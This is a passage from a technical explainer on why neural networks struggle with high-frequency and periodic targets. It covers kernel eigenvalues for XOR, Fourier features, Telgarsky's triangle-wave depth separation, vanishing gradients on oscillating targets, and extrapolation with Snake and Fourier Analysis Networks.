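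For XOR, we can calculate the eigenvalues by hand for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, in which both layers learn. All the weights are initially drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is the sum over the m hidden units divided by √m. Then K(x, x′) is the sum of two averages over the units.

The hidden weights contribute x·x′ times the share of units that are active on both inputs. The output weights contribute the product of a unit's outputs on the two inputs, averaged over units. When the inputs are perpendicular, these outputs are independent and each averages 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so their product averages 1/π ≈ 0.318.

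| Angle between the inputs | x·x′ | Units active on both | From hidden weights | From output weights | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 180° | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four points has itself at 0°, two neighbours at 90° and one opposite point at 180°. To find the eigenvalue of a pattern, we add up K over these four points, with a plus sign where the pattern has the same sign as at the starting point and a minus sign where it has the opposite sign:

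| Pattern at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | Sum | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant: + + + + | K(0°) + 2K(90°) + K(180°) | 2.64 |
| First input alone: + − − + | K(0°) − K(180°) | 2 |
| Second input alone: + + − − | K(0°) − K(180°) | 2 |
| XOR: + − + − | K(0°) − 2K(90°) + K(180°) | 1.36 |

XOR has the smallest eigenvalue of the four, but the largest is less than twice as big. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant pattern in the error shrinks to 1% of its starting size in 16 steps, and the XOR pattern does so in 32. If only the hidden layer learns, the contribution from the output weights disappears, K(90°) becomes 0, and all four eigenvalues are equal. A wide network learns XOR quickly because four points on a circle are too few to form a high-frequency wave. A sine wave with 50 cycles needs many more points, which adds patterns whose eigenvalues are thousands of times smaller than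 the largest.

These averages over units are accurate only when there are many units. They say nothing about the four-unit network that usually fails on XOR.

### Fourier features

The way a network receives its input affects which waves count as fast. Rahaman and colleagues showed this by mapping the interval onto a closed, flower-shaped curve in the plane and giving the network the two coordinates of each point. The target was again a sum of waves, now with frequencies from 20 to 200. Adding petals to the flower weakened the spectral bias and lowered the error. A function that varies slowly across the plane can oscillate quickly along a curve that winds a lot.

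Fourier features use this effect on purpose. Before the first layer, they replace each input v with cos(2πbⱼv) and sin(2πbⱼv) for several fixed frequencies bⱼ. If one of these frequencies is 50, then a wave with 50 cycles, whatever its sideways shift, is a weighted sum of two of the network's inputs.

*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) analysed this with the neural tangent kernel. With Fourier features, the kernel K depends only on the difference between two inputs, and the choice of frequencies controls how quickly its eigenvalues fall. Including higher frequencies raises the eigenvalues of fast waves, so the network learns them sooner.

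In one of their tests, a network with four layers of 256 units had to learn a single image, taking the position of a pixel as input and returning its colour. It trained on a quarter of the pixels, and Tancik and colleagues measured its error on the rest. The scores are in decibels, where 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error:

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
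| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates only | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One wave per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Positional encoding | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Random frequencies from a bell curve | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Positional encoding uses a fixed set of frequencies, each a constant multiple of the one before, along each axis separately. The random frequencies, which point in all directions, did best. Compared with plain coordinates, they cut the squared error by a factor of about 4 on natural images and about 16 on images of text, which have many sharp edges. They also did best on three-dimensional shapes and medical scans.

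The drawback is that someone has to choose the range of frequencies. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal. As they increased the weight on high frequencies, the error on the training points kept falling, but the error on points in between reached a minimum and then rose. With too many high frequencies, neighbouring inputs are almost unrelated under K, so the network can fit every training point and still oscillate between them. With too few high frequencies, training remains slow.

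In a further test, Tancik and colleagues drew 16 frequencies at random from four kinds of distribution. The shape of the distribution made little difference, and the spread of the sampled frequencies was enough to predict the test error. In practice, then, only the spread has to be chosen, and they chose it by trying many values on separate signals. When they let Adam adjust the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies barely moved from their starting values and the results did not improve. A later section on a single sine of unknown frequency explains why gradient descent is so poor at adjusting frequencies, and also covers networks with sine activations.

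### Where the kernel account stops

The kernel account depends on strict conditions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists them, including hidden layers of infinite width, an infinitely small learning rate and weights that hardly move from their starting values. Under the last condition, called lazy training, the hidden units roughly keep their initial kinks, and the network learns mainly by changing how it combines them.

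For finite networks, the theorem that Basri and colleagues relied on requires the number of units to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of examples. For their 1,001 points, that is at least about 10²¹ units, before counting several further factors. They used 4,000 units and their measured rates still followed the theory, so the theorem's conditions are much stricter than necessary for simple waves. Their paper leaves open whether lazy training describes large practical networks.

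The activation function matters too. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network in which the kinks are fixed at equal spacing and only the output weights are trained. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as the fourth power of the width. It grows as the fourth power rather than the square because each output weight controls a whole ramp, and a fast wave cancels more completely against a ramp than against a step. A wave of frequency 50 would therefore take about 10,000 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 5, instead of 100 times as long.

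Hong and colleagues also analysed the Hat activation, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like the tent that fits XOR. When its width matches the spacing of the units, the ratio of the eigenvalues stays bounded, and the theory predicts no spectral bias. To test this, they trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the slow waves first, but the Hat network did not. The starting weights also differed, typically 0.8 in size for Hat and 0.1 for the other two, so this experiment alone doesn't separate the effects of the activation and the starting weights.

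The size of the weights affects the bias, at least for tanh. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, review an argument that does not need a fixed kernel. In a tanh unit with input weight w, the amplitude at angular frequency k is proportional to 1/sinh(πk/(2|w|)), and the gradient at that frequency has the same factor. This factor is over 500 times smaller at k = 4 than at k = 2 when w = 0.5, but only about 2.4 times smaller when w = 5. The preference for slow waves is therefore strong when the starting weights are small and weaker when they are large.

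Xu and colleagues discuss networks that solve the equations of physics, whose solutions often mix slow and fast variation. Classical step-by-step solvers tend to remove fast-varying errors first, while neural networks tend to remove slow-varying ones first. Some remedies in their review combine a classical solver with a network, and others shift or rescale the high frequencies so that the network only has to learn slow waves.

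Architecture also affects the fit. In *Gradient Residual Connections*, Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers on 3,000 noisy points of a function that oscillates slowly to the left of zero and faster to the right. With 32 or 64 units per layer, an ordinary skip connection made the fit worse than having none. Their alternative connection adds the slope of the layer's output to the layer. Two inputs half a cycle apart on a fast wave are close together but have opposite slopes, so the slope helps the network tell them apart. With 16 units per layer, the new connection did much better than the ordinary one, but its advantage over a plain network shrank as the layers grew wider.

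*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) gives the most careful statement of the ordering. Wang and Gu consider models that add up fixed functions and learn only the coefficients, which is also how Hong and colleagues simplified the ReLU network. Under conditions on how quickly the fixed functions and the target weaken at high frequencies, they proved that, after any number of training steps, the share of a wave that the model has learned tends to zero as the wave's frequency goes to infinity. To show that the model learns the lower-frequency wave of a pair first, they need further conditions on the two waves and on the fixed functions.

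In one of Wang and Gu's examples, the model learns every frequency at the same rate. Its fixed functions are sines and cosines of equal size, so every wave among them has the same eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining error at every frequency, so after 100 steps the model has learned 63% of every wave. Wang and Gu also warn that when a target contains two waves, a large difference in their amplitudes can change which one settles first. In the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, a tenfold difference was not enough to do this.

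Wang and Gu also separate two reasons why a fast wave may be missing from a model's output. The fixed functions may be unable to represent much of it, and then more training doesn't help. Or they may represent it well but have small eigenvalues in that direction, which makes training slow. For a single wave, Wang and Gu write the initial rate of learning as the share of the wave that the model can represent times the speed at which it learns that share. Their theorems cover only fixed functions, whereas a full network also moves its kinks as it learns.

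## A triangle wave that depth makes cheap to represent

With one hidden layer, a ReLU network needs about one unit for every kink in its output, so a wave with fifty cycles takes hundreds of units. A second hidden layer can produce more kinks per unit, because its units receive functions that already have kinks. The clearest example is a triangle wave, a zigzag that rises and falls like a sine wave but in straight lines.

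### Folding the interval

The construction starts with the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. This is the two-unit XOR network again, with 2x in place of the sum of the two bits.

Now apply T to its own output. While x moves from 0 to 1/2, T(x) sweeps through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) draws a complete tent over that half. While x moves from 1/2 to 1, T(x) sweeps back again, and T(T(x)) draws the mirror image. Each further application doubles the number of teeth:

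| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T once | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| T twice | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T three times | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After L applications, the output Tᴸ has 2ᴸ linear pieces, each with slope 2ᴸ or −2ᴸ. It has the same crests and troughs as a cosine wave with 2ᴸ⁻¹ cycles.

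A network can compute this with L hidden layers of two units each. For L = 10, that is 20 units with 61 weights and biases, and the output has 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer of m units has at most m + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 units, with 3,070 weights and biases, to produce the same output. For L = 20, the deep network needs 40 units and the one with a single hidden layer needs more than a million.

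### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proved that a small shallow network cannot even come close to the triangle wave. He took 2ᵏ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and labeled them alternately 0 and 1. A deep ReLU network with two units in each of 2k layers labels every point correctly. He counts two layers per tent because he wraps each tent in an extra ReLU that keeps the output at 0 outside the interval. But any network with l layers of at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units each gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong. For k = 43, the deep network has at most 172 units, while two-layer networks with 524,288 units in each layer still mislabel at least a sixth of the points.

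The proof counts pieces and then crossings. If we add a function with p pieces to one with q pieces, the sum has at most p + q pieces. If we feed one into the other, the result can have p × q. Applying these two rules layer by layer shows that a ReLU network with l layers of m units has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. Because the number of layers is in the exponent and the width is only in the base, adding layers raises this limit much faster than adding units.

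A function with p pieces can switch between the answers "above 1/2" and "below 1/2" only so often, and Telgarsky's count gives at most 2p intervals on which the answer stays the same. The labels alternate, so on any interval that contains three or more points, a constant answer is wrong for at least a third of them. Intervals with one or two points hold at most 4p points altogether. With n points in total, the share of wrong labels is therefore at least

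(n − 4p)/(3n)

For example, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it gets at least 207 of 1,024 alternating points wrong, or about 20%, whatever its weights.

A year later, in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) compared functions by their average distance over the whole unit cube instead of on labelled points. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can match to within an average distance of 1/64. The deep network has fewer than 2ᵏ units only from k = 13 onward. At k = 20 it has 24,012 units, and no network with at most 20 layers and 1,048,576 units can match it that closely. The result also covers networks that take maximums, as many image networks do, and sums of decision trees.

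Telgarsky's theorem compares very deep networks with much shallower ones. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved an exponential gap in width between two-layer and three-layer networks, for functions of many inputs. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) extends this to every fixed depth k from 2 upwards. Networks of depth k + 1 can represent some functions with modest width, while networks of depth k need a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs to represent the same functions. All these theorems concern only what networks can represent.

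### Few kinks at the start

A deep network trained on the triangle wave from random weights starts with far fewer linear pieces than the 1,024 in the construction.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length, so arranging the same units in more layers doesn't multiply the count. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number of pieces along a line was close to the number of units at the start of training and stayed within a small factor of it throughout. Our 20 units would therefore start with roughly 20 pieces.

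A unit adds a kink only where its weighted sum crosses zero. With ordinary random weights, these sums have moderate slopes, so each crosses zero only a few times. In the tent network, one tenth-layer unit's sum crosses zero 512 times.

Training might still add pieces if they helped with the task. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested this in a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, by training a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels on random points in the plane. The network started with about 4,600 regions (the two-dimensional version of pieces) and gained only slightly more as it memorised more points. When there was too much to memorise, training failed and the number of regions did not jump. They explain that many regions require either very large slopes or carefully coordinated ones, and that both appear hard to learn with gradient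 descent.

A shallow network also typically starts with most of its kinks outside the interval where the triangle wave needs them. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, calculated where the kinks fall in a random network with one hidden layer. If weights and biases come from the same bell curve centred on zero, a unit's kink lies between −R and R with probability (2/π) arctan R, so about a quarter of the kinks fall between 0 and 1. A network with 1,023 units would start with about 256 kinks in that interval, packed more densely near 0 than near 1, and training would have to move the rest into the interval and space them all evenly. Holmes's calculation covers random networks, not trained ones, but it helps explain why a function that takes one line to describe can be hard for a network to fit.

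### One early weight

The tent network is extremely sensitive to small changes in its weights, even near the right solution. Suppose that in the ten-layer version, the weight on x in the first layer's ReLU(x) unit drops by about 0.2%, from 1 to 511/512. At x = 1/2, the first tent then returns 1 − 1/512 instead of 1. The nine tents above it magnify any difference by up to 2⁹ = 512, so the final output at x = 1/2 goes from 0 to 1, turning a trough into a crest.

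Hanin and Rolnick's first paper shows the same fragility. They built a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, and when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared.

The number of pieces depends on the height of the tent. If every layer uses output weights of 1 and −2 instead of 2 and −4, the tent peaks at 1/2, and all its values lie where the next tent returns its input unchanged. Ten layers then produce the same tent as one, with two pieces instead of 1,024. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies which functions become complicated when applied repeatedly, and relates this to how the function's graph lies relative to the line y = x.

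*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that a small enough change to all the weights never reduces the number of pieces. The weights that give 1,024 pieces therefore fill a region of weight space with some volume, rather than an isolated point. That volume may be so small that a random start is very unlikely to land in it.

### A gradient that cancels out

Training could still succeed from far away if the gradient pointed towards the good region, and for this target it hardly points anywhere. Suppose the target y is +1 on one strip of width 2⁻ⁿ, −1 on the next, and so on, which is the triangle wave reduced to its sign around 1/2. With the hinge loss, while the network's output f stays between −1 and 1, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight θ is

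−(average over x of y(x) × ∂f(x)/∂θ)

At ordinary starting weights, ∂f/∂θ changes slowly with x, say by at most C per unit of x. Its values at matching points of two neighbouring strips then differ by at most C/2ⁿ. Since y has opposite signs at those points, the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving an average of at most C/2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 20 that is less than C × 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every weight at once, so the network is on a plateau. The slow learning of fast waves described earlier is a milder form of the same cancellation.

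Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Suppose that on some sequence of targets, even enormously wide three-layer ReLU networks beat a constant guess only by a margin that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Then gradient descent on a deep network lowers the loss by only a negligible amount, even if the network can represent the target exactly, as long as the network's size, the number of steps and the learning rate grow no faster than a power of n. Shallow networks fail on Telgarsky's function in this way, so gradient descent cannot learn it within these limits.

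Smoothness links the two failures. Three-layer networks can approximate any slowly varying function, including the deep network's derivative ∂f/∂θ with respect to each weight at the start of training. If the target correlated noticeably with one of these derivatives, some three-layer network would do better than guessing. When no three-layer network does, the loss gradient is tiny for every weight, the weights barely change, and the same argument applies at the next step.

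The theorem has several conditions:

- Gradient descent uses the exact gradient over all possible inputs. Malach and colleagues expect a similar result with random noise added to the weights, but not for SGD. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that SGD on one example at a time, with a specially designed network, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm.
- The activation has to be differentiable, so the proof does not cover ReLU as it stands, though Malach and colleagues believe they could extend it.
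- The number of inputs stays fixed while n grows.

According to Malach and colleagues, rescaling the gradient to a normal size would not help in practice either, because the gradient is effectively zero at ordinary numerical precision.

### Coarse and fine detail

Two of these researchers, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, had earlier found the same pattern in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), using a setting where they could vary the difficulty. They used the Cantor set, which we get by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Points in the remaining pieces are labeled +1 and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can classify all of them correctly, as long as the positive points keep a small distance from the edges of their pieces. Much shallower networks need a width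 that grows exponentially with n.

If most of the −1 points come from the wide gaps of the early rounds, a shallow network that ignores the fine structure is right most of the time. If they all come from the narrow gaps of the last round, a shallow network is right only about half the time. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this second case, for large enough n, the exact gradient at a random start is zero with high probability. None of the network's kinks falls inside the tiny intervals that hold the data, so the network is linear on each interval and cannot separate the gap in the middle from its two sides.

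For a network of depth 5 and width 100 and a failure probability of 1%, "large enough" under their condition means at least 43 rounds, with gaps narrower than 10⁻²⁰. Nobody would meet gaps that narrow in real data.

Their experiments show the effect at a much smaller scale, using 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with only five rounds. They trained each network with Adam for a million steps. When the −1 points were spread evenly over the rounds, a wide enough network of depth 5 reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same number of weights. As more of the −1 points were moved to the finest gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply. Other fractals gave similar results, except the Sierpinski triangle, where the balance between coarse and fine points seemed to make no difference to wide networks. That fractal may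 have had too few pieces after five rounds to be difficult.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, if shallow networks do no better than chance on a problem, gradient methods will fail on it with deep networks too. The 2021 theorem proves a version of this for exact gradient descent and three-layer networks.

### Where training does benefit from depth

The theorem allows depth to help. It rules out targets on which shallow networks do no better than guessing, but a target that a shallow network can roughly approximate may still need a deeper network for high accuracy.

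Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found such a case. Their target is a ball indicator, which is 1 if a point with d coordinates lies within distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. The squared distance is a sum of one term per coordinate, so one layer can approximate it and a second nonlinear step can apply the threshold. They proved that gradient descent on a network with a layer of sigmoidal units and a clipped activation at the output learns this target to any accuracy. The width, number of steps and number of examples grow only polynomially with d and the required accuracy.

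For certain distributions of the data, a network with a single non-linear layer cannot get its squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴ unless its width grows exponentially with d. For other distributions, Safran and Lee proved that standard gradient descent on such a network does not get the error below a constant in any reasonable time. The ball indicator changes only once along any line out from the origin, so unlike the triangle wave, it has no rapid alternation to cancel the gradient. The proof simplifies the training by fixing the hidden layer at its random starting weights and training only the output neuron.

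Later work also trains the hidden layers. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) reports that three-layer networks trained with gradient descent on hierarchical targets did better than the best possible shallow network. The experiments include both layer-by-layer training and ordinary training of all layers together.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) went beyond three layers. Their data come from a tree in which a label expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible rules for each symbol. They proved that a convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, learns to recover the label from roughly mᴸ examples. Earlier researchers conjectured that a shallow network needs about m to the power sᴸ, but this has not been proved.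 With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the two formulas give 64 and 65,536.

They also give three conditions under which training layer by layer works. The final output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, the lower layers must be able to fit those parts without also fitting the higher-level parts badly, and fitting the lower-level parts must produce features that later layers can use.

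The triangle wave fails the first condition completely. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is the output of every tent in the stack. Let u be the output of any tent before the last. The final output comes from applying one or more further tents to u, which gives a function symmetric around u = 1/2, so its correlation with u is exactly zero. A layer that had learned the first tent perfectly would therefore have an output uncorrelated with the target, and learning that tent would not by itself reduce the loss.

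In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) chose targets for which partial progress does reduce the error. The inputs are d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is a weighted sum that includes products of neighbouring pairs, of fours, of eights and so on up to the product of all d. A network can learn the pairs first, multiply them to get the fours, and continue upwards, because each level is itself part of the target. They proved that a network with about log₂ d layers learns these targets efficiently, while networks with a fixed number of layers and moderate width and weights cannot even represent them accurately once d is large. Their training method is coordinate descent applied to one layer at a time, not ordinary gradient descent on the whole network, and the limit on fixed-depth networks covers smooth activations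 such as tanh but not ReLU.

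## A sine wave beyond the training range

In the cases so far, weights that compute the wave existed but were hard to find. If a network with the usual activations has to continue a sine wave indefinitely past the training data, no such weights exist.

### A straight line or a constant

A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer has one kink per unit. Beyond the rightmost kink, each unit is either always active or always at zero, so the output is a straight line whose slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ. For example, the tent that fits XOR is the line 2 − s beyond s = 1. More layers can multiply the kinks, but their number stays finite, so a deep ReLU network also ends in a straight line on each side.

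No straight line can follow a sine wave. If the line slopes, its error grows without limit, and if it is flat, it misses either every crest or every trough by at least 1. Its largest error is therefore at least 1, so it does no better than a network that always outputs 0.

A tanh network has the same problem. Each unit in the first layer levels off at 1 or −1, so every later layer receives almost constant inputs and returns almost constant outputs.

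Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved this for any number of inputs and any fixed depth and width. They choose a direction u and follow the output f(zu) as the distance z from the origin grows:

- In a ReLU network, f(zu) gets arbitrarily close to a straight-line function of z.
- In a tanh network, f(zu) approaches a constant.

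The line and the constant depend on the direction and on the network's weights. The proofs use only the activation's behaviour at very large positive and negative inputs, so the results also hold for activations similar to ReLU, such as Leaky ReLU and Swish.

This doesn't contradict the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that for any given bounded interval, a wide enough network can approximate the function there. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units has at most 513 linear pieces, so its output can match the sign of sin x over at most 514 half-waves, or 257 cycles, an interval of length about 1,600. A longer interval needs a wider network, and no finite width is enough for the whole line.

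### Just outside the data

Trained ReLU networks stop following a sine wave long before they run out of linear pieces. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units to fit x, tanh x, sin x and x², using points between −5 and 5 but leaving out those between −1 and 1. They repeated each experiment 21 times. Beyond the range of the data, the outputs of the ReLU networks diverged towards plus or minus infinity, and those of the tanh networks levelled off.

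The gap in the middle is a much easier test for the sine, because a straight line joining the wave's values at −1 and 1 is never more than 0.06 away from the wave. So the networks could fill the gap without having learned anything about periods.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured how soon the straight line begins. They fitted lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks outside the training range. These lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, across different network depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

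They also proved that, for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer under the conditions of the neural tangent kernel, the slope of the output differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. This theorem is about trained networks, whereas Ziyin and colleagues' theorems hold for every choice of weights.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Tanh networks could continue a tanh function beyond the training range, and networks with cosine activations could continue a cosine. Xu and colleagues concluded that a network extrapolates well when its activation resembles the target. They tested the cosine networks with only one or two input variables, because these networks are hard to train with more.

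### The Snake activation

Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation that rises like ReLU's active side but also contains a wave:

Snakeₐ(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

In the Snake activation function, x + sin²(ax)/a, the number a controls the frequency. Since sin²(ax) = (1 − cos 2ax)/2, the function is a straight line plus a cosine of angular frequency 2a. Its slope is 1 + sin 2ax, which is never negative, so Snake never decreases. Its designers wanted this property because a plain sine goes up and down. Shifting a sine's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, so the loss surface has infinitely many copies of the same local minima.

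Two Snake units are enough to represent a cosine exactly. Adding Snakeₐ(x) and Snakeₐ(−x) cancels the straight-line parts and leaves (1 − cos 2ax)/a. With a = 1, this gives

cos x = 1 − Snake₁(x/2) − Snake₁(−x/2)

for every x. A shift of the input turns the cosine into a sine.

A Fourier series builds a periodic function out of sines and cosines, so Snake networks can reproduce it term by term. Ziyin and colleagues used this to prove their universal extrapolation theorem, which states that a Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function with piecewise continuous slope to any accuracy over the whole real line. The theorem also holds for the activations sin x, cos x, x + sin x and x + cos x.

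They tested Snake on two sets of temperature data. The first was the average weekly temperature on Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo, from April 2008 onwards. A Snake network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which learned the parameter a along with its weights, fitted the training data, and its predictions beyond that data had the correct period. The ReLU and tanh networks did not even fit the training data well.

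The second set had only 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days, none of them between midnight and 8 am. Twenty days after the last measurement, the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C. The Snake network's predictions stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Their average daily cycle peaked at around 4 pm and was lowest at around 4 am, as medical studies would suggest. There was no test set, so Ziyin and colleagues could only compare the forecast with general knowledge about body temperature.

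Both of these quantities follow a real cycle, but a periodic activation can also continue a cycle that the data only appear to contain. The same paper used Snake to forecast an index of US share prices. Snake had the lowest error on the four test months, February to May 2020, but its longer forecast was a downturn lasting until early 2022. Share prices instead rose to record highs.

### Many continuations fit the same data

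The data inside the training range often cannot settle which continuation is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin x with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how reliably any method can tell two such candidates apart from noisy data. If the candidates have a root-mean-square difference of ε within the training range, and there are n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, no method can guarantee a correct choice with probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 1,000 measurements and σ = 0.1, the limit is 59%,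 compared with 50% for guessing.

Two sines with slightly different frequencies are also hard to tell apart. If a network learns sin(1.01x) instead of sin x, its error between −5 and 5 is at most 0.05. But by x = 314, after 50 cycles, its crests fall where sin x has troughs.

Something other than the data therefore has to favour the right continuation, and in a Snake network this is partly the parameter a. A unit with input weight w produces a wave of angular frequency 2aw, so scaling a changes the frequency just as scaling w does. The value of a doesn't limit which waves the network can represent, but it sets the frequencies at which training starts.

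Ziyin and colleagues recommend setting Snake's parameter a between 5 and 50 for periodic data, and to about 0.5 for tasks such as image classification. When they trained Snake networks on sin x + sin(4x)/4, the network with a = 1 smoothed over the faster wave as if it were noise, while the one with a = 16 appeared to learn it. Choosing a good value of a requires some idea of the data's frequencies in advance.

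### When the period is known

If we know the period, we can put it into the network's input. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network with five hidden layers of 256 units each on sin x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, the average error was 155.9% of the wave's average size, which is worse than always predicting 0. With sin x and cos x as the inputs, it was 0.3%. Both networks had the same error within the training range.

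The two new inputs are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Every x beyond the training range maps to a part of the circle that the training data already cover, so the network only has to interpolate.

This works less well when the frequencies are only roughly right. In a test with several inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error outside the training range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 with the exact frequency and 0.554 with no waves. Inside the training range, its error was slightly lower than with the exact frequency.

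In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) gave networks sines and cosines with the fixed frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They trained the networks on inputs between 0 and 0.7 and tested them between 0.7 and 1. The networks extrapolated well when the target had 24 cycles between 0 and 1, but failed at about 22.6 cycles and did poorly at 17.

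A wave with an even number of cycles, such as 24, repeats after a distance of 0.5, and so does every input wave except the one with frequency 1. The inputs at 0.8 are therefore nearly the same as those at 0.3, which the network saw in training. This probably explains much of the network's success at 24 cycles.

Powell and colleagues also tried replacing the waves with the binary digits of x. The networks then extrapolated at 24 and 22.6 cycles but still did poorly at 17. Powell and colleagues offer no explanation. They tested only one network design, on exactly periodic signals, and never beyond x = 1.

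### When the network has to learn the period

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, followed the setup of the Snake paper but could not reproduce its success. Their Snake networks often ended up with very high frequencies, which made the units almost linear, and the networks connected the training points with nearly straight lines.

They then compared several kinds of network on sums and products of simple waves. They trained each network on ten periods of a signal and tested it on the five periods before and the five after. The signals lay between −1 and 1, and the periods between 0.5 and 1. These are the mean squared errors for signals without noise:

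| Network | Error outside the training range |
| --- | --- |
| x + sin x | 5.095 |
| Snake, learned a | 0.391 |
| Snake, fixed a | 0.375 |
| Sine | 0.209 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Search over periods | 0.046 |

The Snake results are poor, given that always predicting 0 for a sine of amplitude 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Snake did worse than the plain sine it was meant to improve on, and learning its parameter *a* made it slightly worse.

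The recurrent network had an easier task, since it predicts each value from the previous seven rather than from x alone. Ziyin and colleagues had found the opposite ranking when they trained a recurrent network and a Snake network on a single slow, noisy sine. Their recurrent network was also more basic, so the two comparisons don't directly contradict each other.

Belcak and Wattenhofer also trained a single Snake unit to match another Snake unit with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs reached 1, and the rest settled in nearby local minima. The next section explains why gradient descent adjusts frequencies so poorly.

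Aguilar and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models. They trained three kinds of sequence model to output a label that depended only on position within a repeating cycle. When the models received a wave with the cycle's exact period, they made almost no errors beyond the training length. When the models had to learn the frequencies, training did not reliably find the right ones.

### Fourier Analysis Networks

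*FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most positive recent results. It introduced the Fourier Analysis Network, in which each layer computes cosines for a quarter of its outputs, sines for another quarter and an ordinary activation for the rest. The network learns the frequencies in training. In the paper's plots, it continued simple and complicated periodic functions well beyond the training range, while an ordinary network, a Transformer and a Snake network did not.

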